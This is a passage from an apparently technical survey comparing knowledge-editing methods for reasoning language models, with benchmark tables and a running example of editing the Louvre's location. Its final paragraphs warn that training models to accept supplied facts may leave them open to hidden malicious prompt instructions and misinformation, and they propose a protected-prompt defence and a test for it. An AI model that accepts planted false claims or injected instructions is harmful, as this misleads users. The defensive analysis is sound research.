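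In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, CODE's self-refutation rate on false facts was between 4.4% and 11.9%, depending on the model and question type, while the worst of the other editors reached 57.6%. Its final answers were right on up to 75.3% of two-hop questions. The best results, apparently with added multi-hop training questions like those in *CaKE*, were a self-refutation rate of 1.8% and a multi-hop accuracy of 83.5%. Nobody seems to have tried CODE on a reasoning model, where long traces would provide the most opportunities for its token-by-token corrections.

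### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Tested on a reasoning model? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Yes, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B | Tens of thousands of documents per fact |
| SGR-Edit | No | One generated explanation per fact, then a normal edit |
| *CaKE* | No, and only with direct answers | About $20 of generated text for a whole dataset, plus LoRA training |
| Stories and questions | Yes, Qwen3-32B | 0.1 to 0.6 GPU-hours per fact |
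| EtCon | Once, on a 7B model, with no rival editor | Six seconds per edit, then at least an hour on eight GPUs |
| CODE | No | A story per fact and two rounds of training |

For a reasoning model, training on stories and questions has the best evidence and is the natural first choice for a few dozen to a few thousand facts. The training should use only answers if the new facts are plausible updates, but full traces if they contradict what the model has firmly learned. Synthetic documents may be worth the resources they require for a handful of important facts that must withstand long reasoning and argument.

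Edits are harder to make one after another. Gao and colleagues split the false facts into five batches and trained the model on one batch at a time. After the last batch, the model, when it reasoned, still correctly answered 82.9% of multi-hop questions about the earlier batches. EtCon has the longest published sequence, at 3,000 edits, but it lost about a fifth of its successes between 1,000 and 3,000 edits.

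When computing power is limited, the practical option is AlphaEdit with an explanation as its target. It only partly fixes the problem, and its side effects depend on the model. After 100 medical edits, accuracy on a separate set of medical questions fell by 9.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 28.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B. If even small side effects are unacceptable, none of these methods is safe without testing the edited model on many unrelated questions, because they all change weights that other facts share.

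### When the model has learned only the question format

Training on questions can make an edit look more successful than it is. The model may learn to answer "Vienna" to questions like those in training but still reach "Paris" when it reasons about others. The clearest sign is a high score on the trained type of question and a much lower score on other types that need the same fact.

EtCon, which rewarded only answers to direct questions, gave more right answers overall than AlphaEdit, but a smaller share of what it had learned carried over to reasoning. On *MQuAKE* cases with a single edit, EtCon's model recalled 54.1% of the edited facts, and the unedited model could answer 69.1% of the two-hop questions with their original facts. If the edited model used its new facts as well as its old ones, it should have answered about 0.541 × 69.1% ≈ 37% of the two-hop questions, but it answered 24.2%.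 AlphaEdit's model recalled only 20.4% of the edited facts, but its 13.9% on two-hop questions almost exactly matched the expected 14%.

The story method did better on a test of this kind. Gao and colleagues reworded the multi-hop questions and also turned them into true-or-false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. On false facts, the model trained on traces scored 82.8% on these versions and 83.0% on the originals. But the test prompts kept the instructions and answer tags from training, so a stricter test would change those as well.

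A developer can check for this by leaving one type of question out of the training. For the Louvre, the training might cover rivers and page numbers, and the test might ask for a travel plan from Madrid to see the *Mona Lisa*, without mentioning a question to answer or a format to use. The test should also ask the trained question about a different subject, such as "Which river flows through the city where the Prado stands?" If the model answers "the Danube", it has learned to give that answer to the question regardless of the museum. If the final answers are right but the traces are empty or still place the Louvre in Paris, the training has changed the model's final answers without changing its reasoning.

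## Supplying the new fact as text to a model that reasons

In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt as a sentence, such as "The Louvre stands in Vienna", instead of changing the model's weights. It works only if the system finds the right sentence and the model then follows it in its reasoning trace.

### Retrieving the fact

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, proposed Selective Contextual Reasoning, or SCR, as a replacement for editing weights. It needs no training and has three steps:

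1. A retriever searches a store of updated facts for the ones closest to the question.
2. The model judges whether those facts are relevant.
3. If they are, the model answers with the facts in its prompt. If not, it sees only the question.

Ren and colleagues ran SCR on the DeepSeek reasoning model that they had also edited with ROME and AlphaEdit. These are the percentages with one fact in the store and with 100:

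| Dataset | Stored facts | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 1 | 85 | 84 | 15.5 | 41.9 |
| | 100 | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |
| WikiData-counterfact | 1 | 72 | 67 | 23.5 | 34.8 |
| | 100 | 84 | 76 | 15.7 | 35.7 |

On single ZsRE edits, no weight editor scored above 43% on reliability or 18% on portability. Even with SCR, the model got more than half of the portability questions wrong.

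Poor retrieval can't be the reason when the store holds only one fact. The model may have classified the fact as irrelevant, failed to use it in the trace, or lacked the other facts the question needed. The last is a serious possibility, because the unedited model answered only 15.5% of the unrelated ZsRE questions correctly. To separate these causes, a tester would need to know how many portability questions the model could answer with the original facts.

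The relevance check may account for many of the failures. With SCR on Qwen3-14B, reliability was 49% with one stored fact and 85% with the whole dataset stored, even though a larger store gives the retriever more wrong facts to choose from. On the ordinary Llama-3.1 model with 1,000 stored facts, retrieving five facts instead of one raised reliability from 76% to 91% but portability only from 40% to 45%.

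The reasoning model was only slightly better than the ordinary one at using what it retrieved. With 100 stored ZsRE facts, portability was 45.3% on the reasoning model and 42.9% on Llama-3.1. Because SCR prompts the model for an answer without explanation, this comparison is weak evidence of how a long reasoning trace would affect portability.

### Giving the model exactly the facts it lacks

TRACK, which Feng and colleagues published in January 2026, removes retrieval from the test. It has 1,500 problems, split evenly among question answering, coding and mathematics. The question-answering problems are chains of two to six facts from Wikidata as of September 2025. The coding problems depend on using library functions correctly, such as the one that replaced an older way of joining tables. In the mathematics problems, the "facts" are steps of the solution.

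The test first identifies the facts each model lacks by asking about every fact ten times and counting it as known if the right answer is the most common one. Then it gives the model the missing facts after the question. Feng and colleagues treat each gap as a conflict with the model's knowledge, but they instruct the model to guess if necessary during probing. Some gaps are therefore facts the model never learned, and these should be easier to supply than a fact that contradicts a firm belief.

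Each cell in the table below gives two percentages: Answer Pass (right final answers) and Holistic Pass (right final answers whose traces also entail every fact). In the last row of each group, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the short traces and o4-mini wrote the long ones.

| Problems | Model | No facts supplied | Facts, short trace | Facts, long thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Llama-3.2 11B | 32.6 / 12.5 | 34.0 / 13.1 | – |
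| | Qwen-3 1.7B | 17.1 / 4.5 | 90.9 / 83.6 | 51.2 / 6.4 |
| | Qwen-3 4B | 26.2 / 7.7 | 94.1 / 80.5 | 63.4 / 46.9 |
| | Qwen-3 8B | 26.8 / 10.3 | 91.6 / 77.7 | 93.7 / 73.6 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini | 49.8 / 22.9 | 93.7 / 70.8 | 93.8 / 79.6 |
| Code | Qwen-3 8B | 39.7 / 27.2 | 40.6 / 27.8 | 32.1 / 26.5 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini | 48.0 / 35.9 | 49.2 / 36.8 | 48.1 / 40.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen-3 1.7B | 58.6 / 48.3 | 57.6 / 49.2 | 75.6 / 7.1 |
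| | Qwen-3 8B | 85.0 / 68.8 | 87.0 / 70.7 | 82.2 / 70.7 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini | 94.0 / 79.3 | 98.7 / 86.4 | 98.7 / 87.2 |

On the Wikidata questions, supplying the facts greatly improved the accuracy of the Qwen and OpenAI models but barely helped the Llama models. The largest Llama model gained 1.4 points, while a Qwen model less than a sixth of its size gained 74, so the difference probably comes from how the Llama models handled this prompt.

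Feng and colleagues conclude that supplying correct facts can make a model do worse than supplying none. With short traces, the evidence for this is weak, since the largest fall in Holistic Pass on any model was 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. The big falls came with long thinking, but each model had only one run without facts, apparently with short traces, so those comparisons change both the facts and the amount of thinking. On code, for instance, Qwen-3 8B got 39.7% of answers right without facts, 32.1% with facts and long thinking, and 40.6% with facts and a short trace, so the long thinking seems to have caused the drop.

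Holistic Pass is also hard to interpret when a model thinks for a long time. On mathematics, Qwen-3 1.7B got more answers right when it thought for longer, yet its Holistic Pass dropped from 49.2% to 7.1%. The model may have skipped steps in the text that the judge read. OpenAI doesn't show users o4-mini's full trace, so the judge can only have read the steps in that model's visible answer.

Final answers are the safer guide, and on the Wikidata questions the effect of long thinking on them depended on model size. It lowered the scores of the two smaller Qwen models by 31 and 40 points but made little difference to the 8B model. O4-mini did as well as GPT-4.1-mini. These results give no sign that reasoning leads a capable model to reject a true, recent fact that the prompt tells it to use.

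### When the prompt holds many facts

Feng and colleagues also pooled the missing facts of 10, 100 or 500 questions and put the whole pool in every prompt. These are the Holistic Pass percentages on the Wikidata questions:

| Model | 1 question's facts | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B, short trace | 83.6 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B, short trace | 77.7 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
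| Qwen-3 8B, long thinking | 73.6 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| o4-mini | 79.6 | 80.3 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

With the largest pool, Qwen-3 8B did about as badly when thinking as it had with no facts (10.3%). The OpenAI models barely changed. The published breakdown gives only Holistic Pass, so it's unclear how far the final answers fell. On code and mathematics, the size of the pool mostly made little difference, which is unsurprising because the facts hadn't helped much there anyway.

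### Ignoring a fact and reasoning badly with it

To find where the reasoning broke, Feng and colleagues checked each required fact in the short traces. They counted the first fact that a trace did not entail as a direct failure, and any later ones as error propagation. Averaged over the models, direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of the facts, depending on the kind of problem, and error propagation another 7.6% to 32.2%. Direct failures included facts the model already knew, so not all of them are cases of a model using its own version of a fact instead of the supplied one.

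The second kind of failure is a wrong answer from a trace that has all its facts right. This was rare on the Wikidata questions. Qwen-3 4B's traces entailed every fact in 82.5% of cases, and both entailed every fact and led to a correct answer in 80.6%, so the model got about one in 40 questions wrong when it had all the facts. In mathematics, it got about one in seven such questions wrong. On code, o4-mini used every function correctly in 76.7% of cases, but it both did this and produced a working program in only 40.4%.

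Code is a poor test of whether a model follows a supplied fact. The two OpenAI models already had the facts they needed for 381 of the 500 coding problems, so there was nothing to supply. On the other 119, supplying the missing facts raised the share of right answers only from 51.3% to 51.7% with short traces. The models could often write a working program without the listed function, and often failed for other reasons when they had it.

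### Rewriting a trace that conflicts with the new fact

SCR searches the store once, using the question. That could fail on the *Mona Lisa* question, which never names the Louvre. Wang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, search with the steps of the trace instead. Their method, EditCoT, works like this:

1. The unedited model answers the question and then writes a trace that leads to its answer: "The *Mona Lisa* hangs in the Louvre. The Louvre is in Paris."
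2. The system uses each step as a search query. The second step brings up the new fact about Vienna.
3. The model classifies the retrieved fact as conflicting with the trace, supporting it or irrelevant to it.
4. If there is a conflict, a second model, the editor, rewrites the trace around the new fact. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no conflict remains or the system reaches its limit.
5. The unedited model reads the final trace and answers.

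The editor needs training only once, because it learns how to rewrite a trace, not any particular fact. To produce the training data, the model first answered a question with Wikipedia passages in its prompt, then restarted from partway through that trace without the passages. If the two versions disagreed both at the step where they split and in their answers, the pair became an example of a bad trace and its correction. A few hundred of these pairs were enough to train the editor.

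On the 3,000 false-fact cases from *MQuAKE*, EditCoT answered 35.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly with Llama-3-8B and 34.2% with Qwen2.5-14B. ROME scored 4.0% and 0.0%, and plain retrieval scored about 10% on both. The strongest other method was RAE, which keeps the facts in a graph and searches it for the chain that the question needs. RAE beat EditCoT on Llama (54.1%) but not on Qwen (26.9%). It also beat EditCoT on GPT-4o, 59.7% to 45.0%, in a test where an 8B Llama model rewrote GPT-4o's traces. The wrong labels in this set probably lower all these scores.

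RAE needs facts that fit into a graph, while EditCoT also works with ordinary sentences. EditCoT scored 58.3% on multiple-choice questions about changes in Chinese law, compared with 47.2% for plain retrieval.

Both added parts improve accuracy. In a smaller test with Llama, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 32.3% without the conflict check, and to 29.7% when an untrained model did the rewriting. The conflict check also helps preserve answers to questions outside the scope of the edits, where accuracy was 65.2% before editing, 59.7% with EditCoT and 34.3% with plain retrieval.

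Wang and colleagues tested only ordinary models, whose traces are a few sentences long. A reasoning model's trace could require hundreds of searches, and in the last step the model could start reasoning again and reject the rewritten trace.

### Training the model to reason from supplied facts

Other methods train the model to write a trace that uses the facts in its prompt. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduced Reason-KE in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*. Each Reason-KE trace has four stages, in which the model acknowledges the supplied facts, decides which are relevant, applies only those, and reasons to an answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote example traces in this form for false-fact questions from *MQuAKE*, and Qwen2.5-7B learned to imitate them.

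The test used the 3,000-case set, which shares no cases with the training data. Each prompt contained the facts that the question needed, sometimes with irrelevant ones (distractors) added. Reason-KE therefore never had to find the right facts in a large store. These are the average percentages over questions with two, three and four hops:

| Method | No distractors | Most distractors |
|---|---|---|
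| EditCoT | 62.6 | 33.9 |
| RAE | 78.8 | 67.9 |
| Reason-KE, trained on answers only | 92.0 | 38.4 |
| Reason-KE | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| Reason-KE++ | 98.4 | 93.4 |

Without distractors, a model trained on bare answers did nearly as well as one trained on traces. One reason may be that in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases, the final answer is the new object in one of the supplied facts, so a model could copy it from the prompt. With distractors, a model can't simply copy the object it sees, and the traces become essential.

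Reason-KE was less accurate outside those cases. It scored about 97% on them with or without distractors, so given its overall averages, its accuracy on the remaining cases must have been about 89% without distractors and 73% with the most. That is still well ahead of RAE, which scored roughly 53% and 40% by the same calculation. On DUNE, a benchmark with other kinds of edits, Reason-KE led EditCoT by only 1 to 5 points without distractors, so some of its advantage on *MQuAKE* probably comes from training on similar questions.

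A model can also copy the form of the stages and still follow its old knowledge. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-KE++*, give the example of a trace that concludes "Houston" from "NASA" although the prompt contains an edit that says otherwise. Their remedy is to reward correct steps. The model first learns a slightly different form from examples: acknowledge the facts, split the question into sub-questions, and answer them in turn. Reinforcement learning then scores each trace as

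R = αP + (1 − α)O

O measures whether the final answer is right. P measures the process, based on whether the number of sub-questions is correct, how close they are in meaning to the reference sub-questions, and what share of their answers is right. A trace in the wrong format gets −1.

Suppose a trace on the river question puts the Louvre in Paris but still ends with "the Danube". A reward based only on the answer would be 1. With α = 0.5 and equal weights for the three parts of P (both assumed for this example), P is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.83 and the reward is 0.92. A fully correct trace gets 1, so the penalty for the wrong step is small. With α = 0.9, the reward would fall to 0.85.

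Averaged over all the distractor settings, Reason-KE++ scored 95.5%, compared with 90.2% for Reason-KE. Training that rewarded only final answers also raised accuracy, but "hops accuracy" was 19%. This appears to be the share of traces with the right number of steps. If so, the model mostly stopped splitting up questions as it had learned to, though its reasoning was not necessarily false. Either way, a developer who relies on the trace to check whether the model used an edit would lose much of that evidence.

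CoT2Edit, the method in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, trains a model on reasoning traces and supplies facts through retrieval. The training examples come from about 2,000 *MQuAKE* cases, 1,000 passages of ordinary prose, and about 10,000 generated questions whose answers the team checked against Wikipedia. After the model learns from these examples, the team trains it with reinforcement learning and adds its best traces to the training data for the next round. When the model is asked a question, a retriever finds the stored fact most similar to the question and adds that fact to the prompt.

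The team trained Llama3-8B, Falcon3-10B and Qwen3-14B once each and tested them on six benchmarks. The method reached 92% on edits given as ordinary prose, about 20 points above IKE. With 20,000 to 30,000 stored facts, it scored 89% on paraphrases and 93% on questions about neighbouring subjects.

Its reward covers only the final answer and the format, including whether the trace contains words such as "step" or "knowledge". This is similar to the kind of reward that went wrong in the *Reason-KE++* experiment. If the retriever returns only one fact, the model will lack one of the edits it needs for a question that depends on two.

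CRANE, a method by Huang and colleagues for models that take images, also uses retrieval. It rewards the model for following the edit, to address IKE's failures on pictures that contradict the edit.

### Choosing between text and weights

Text is the better starting point for a model that reasons when the facts are numerous or change often. On TRACK's Wikidata questions, Qwen-3 8B had a Holistic Pass of 77.7% with the missing facts in its prompt, but only 10.4% after light LoRA training on the same facts. Methods that train on stories and questions do far better than this LoRA training, but they take GPU time for every fact, whereas a developer can add or delete a line of text instantly. Text is also the only option when the developer can't access the model's weights.

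Supplying the new fact as text leaves the original in the weights, so it is the wrong choice if the aim is to remove a fact. It also depends on retrieval. If the system doesn't find the sentence about Vienna, the model will probably still answer Paris. Retrieval is most likely to fail on questions that never name the edited subject, so a reasoning model may need to search again while it writes its trace. A weight edit that survives reasoning needs no search, so it is better suited to a few important facts that could come up anywhere.

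Retrieving more facts makes it less likely that the right one is missed, but smaller models then struggle to pick it out. Developers should measure both effects on the model they are using, starting with perhaps three to five retrieved facts.

Supplying facts as text adds few tokens if the retriever is selective. A Wikidata fact in TRACK averages about 12 tokens, so four of them add around 50. Including all the facts for 500 questions could add nearly 25,000 to every prompt. SCR's extra steps also take time. On Llama-3.1, with answers limited to 50 tokens, Ren and colleagues measured 1.67 seconds per question with SCR and 0.83 with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit took 14 seconds to make each edit, so it would save time only after about 17 questions per edited fact. The extra 0.84 seconds would hardly matter with a long trace, unless the model also reasons at length about whether each fact is relevant.

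Combining the two approaches didn't help in the only test that tried it. With 1,000 facts on Llama-3.1, SCR alone scored 46.3% on portability, and SCR on top of AlphaEdit scored 29.5%. Reliability was about the same.

Training a model to obey supplied facts carries risks. Feng and colleagues warn that models that do well on their benchmark could be more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, and could spread misinformation. The risk is greater with Reason-KE, because its training facts are false and the model learns to accept them. Its distractors are irrelevant to the question, not untrue, so they train the model to check a claim's relevance but not its truth.

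A developer could reduce this risk by keeping edits in a protected part of the prompt that users can't write to. The training data could then include false claims from users and web pages, with reasoning traces that question them. To check the result, a tester can put "The Louvre stands in Vienna" first in the protected part and then in a user's message. The model should reason from the claim in the first case and challenge it in the second.
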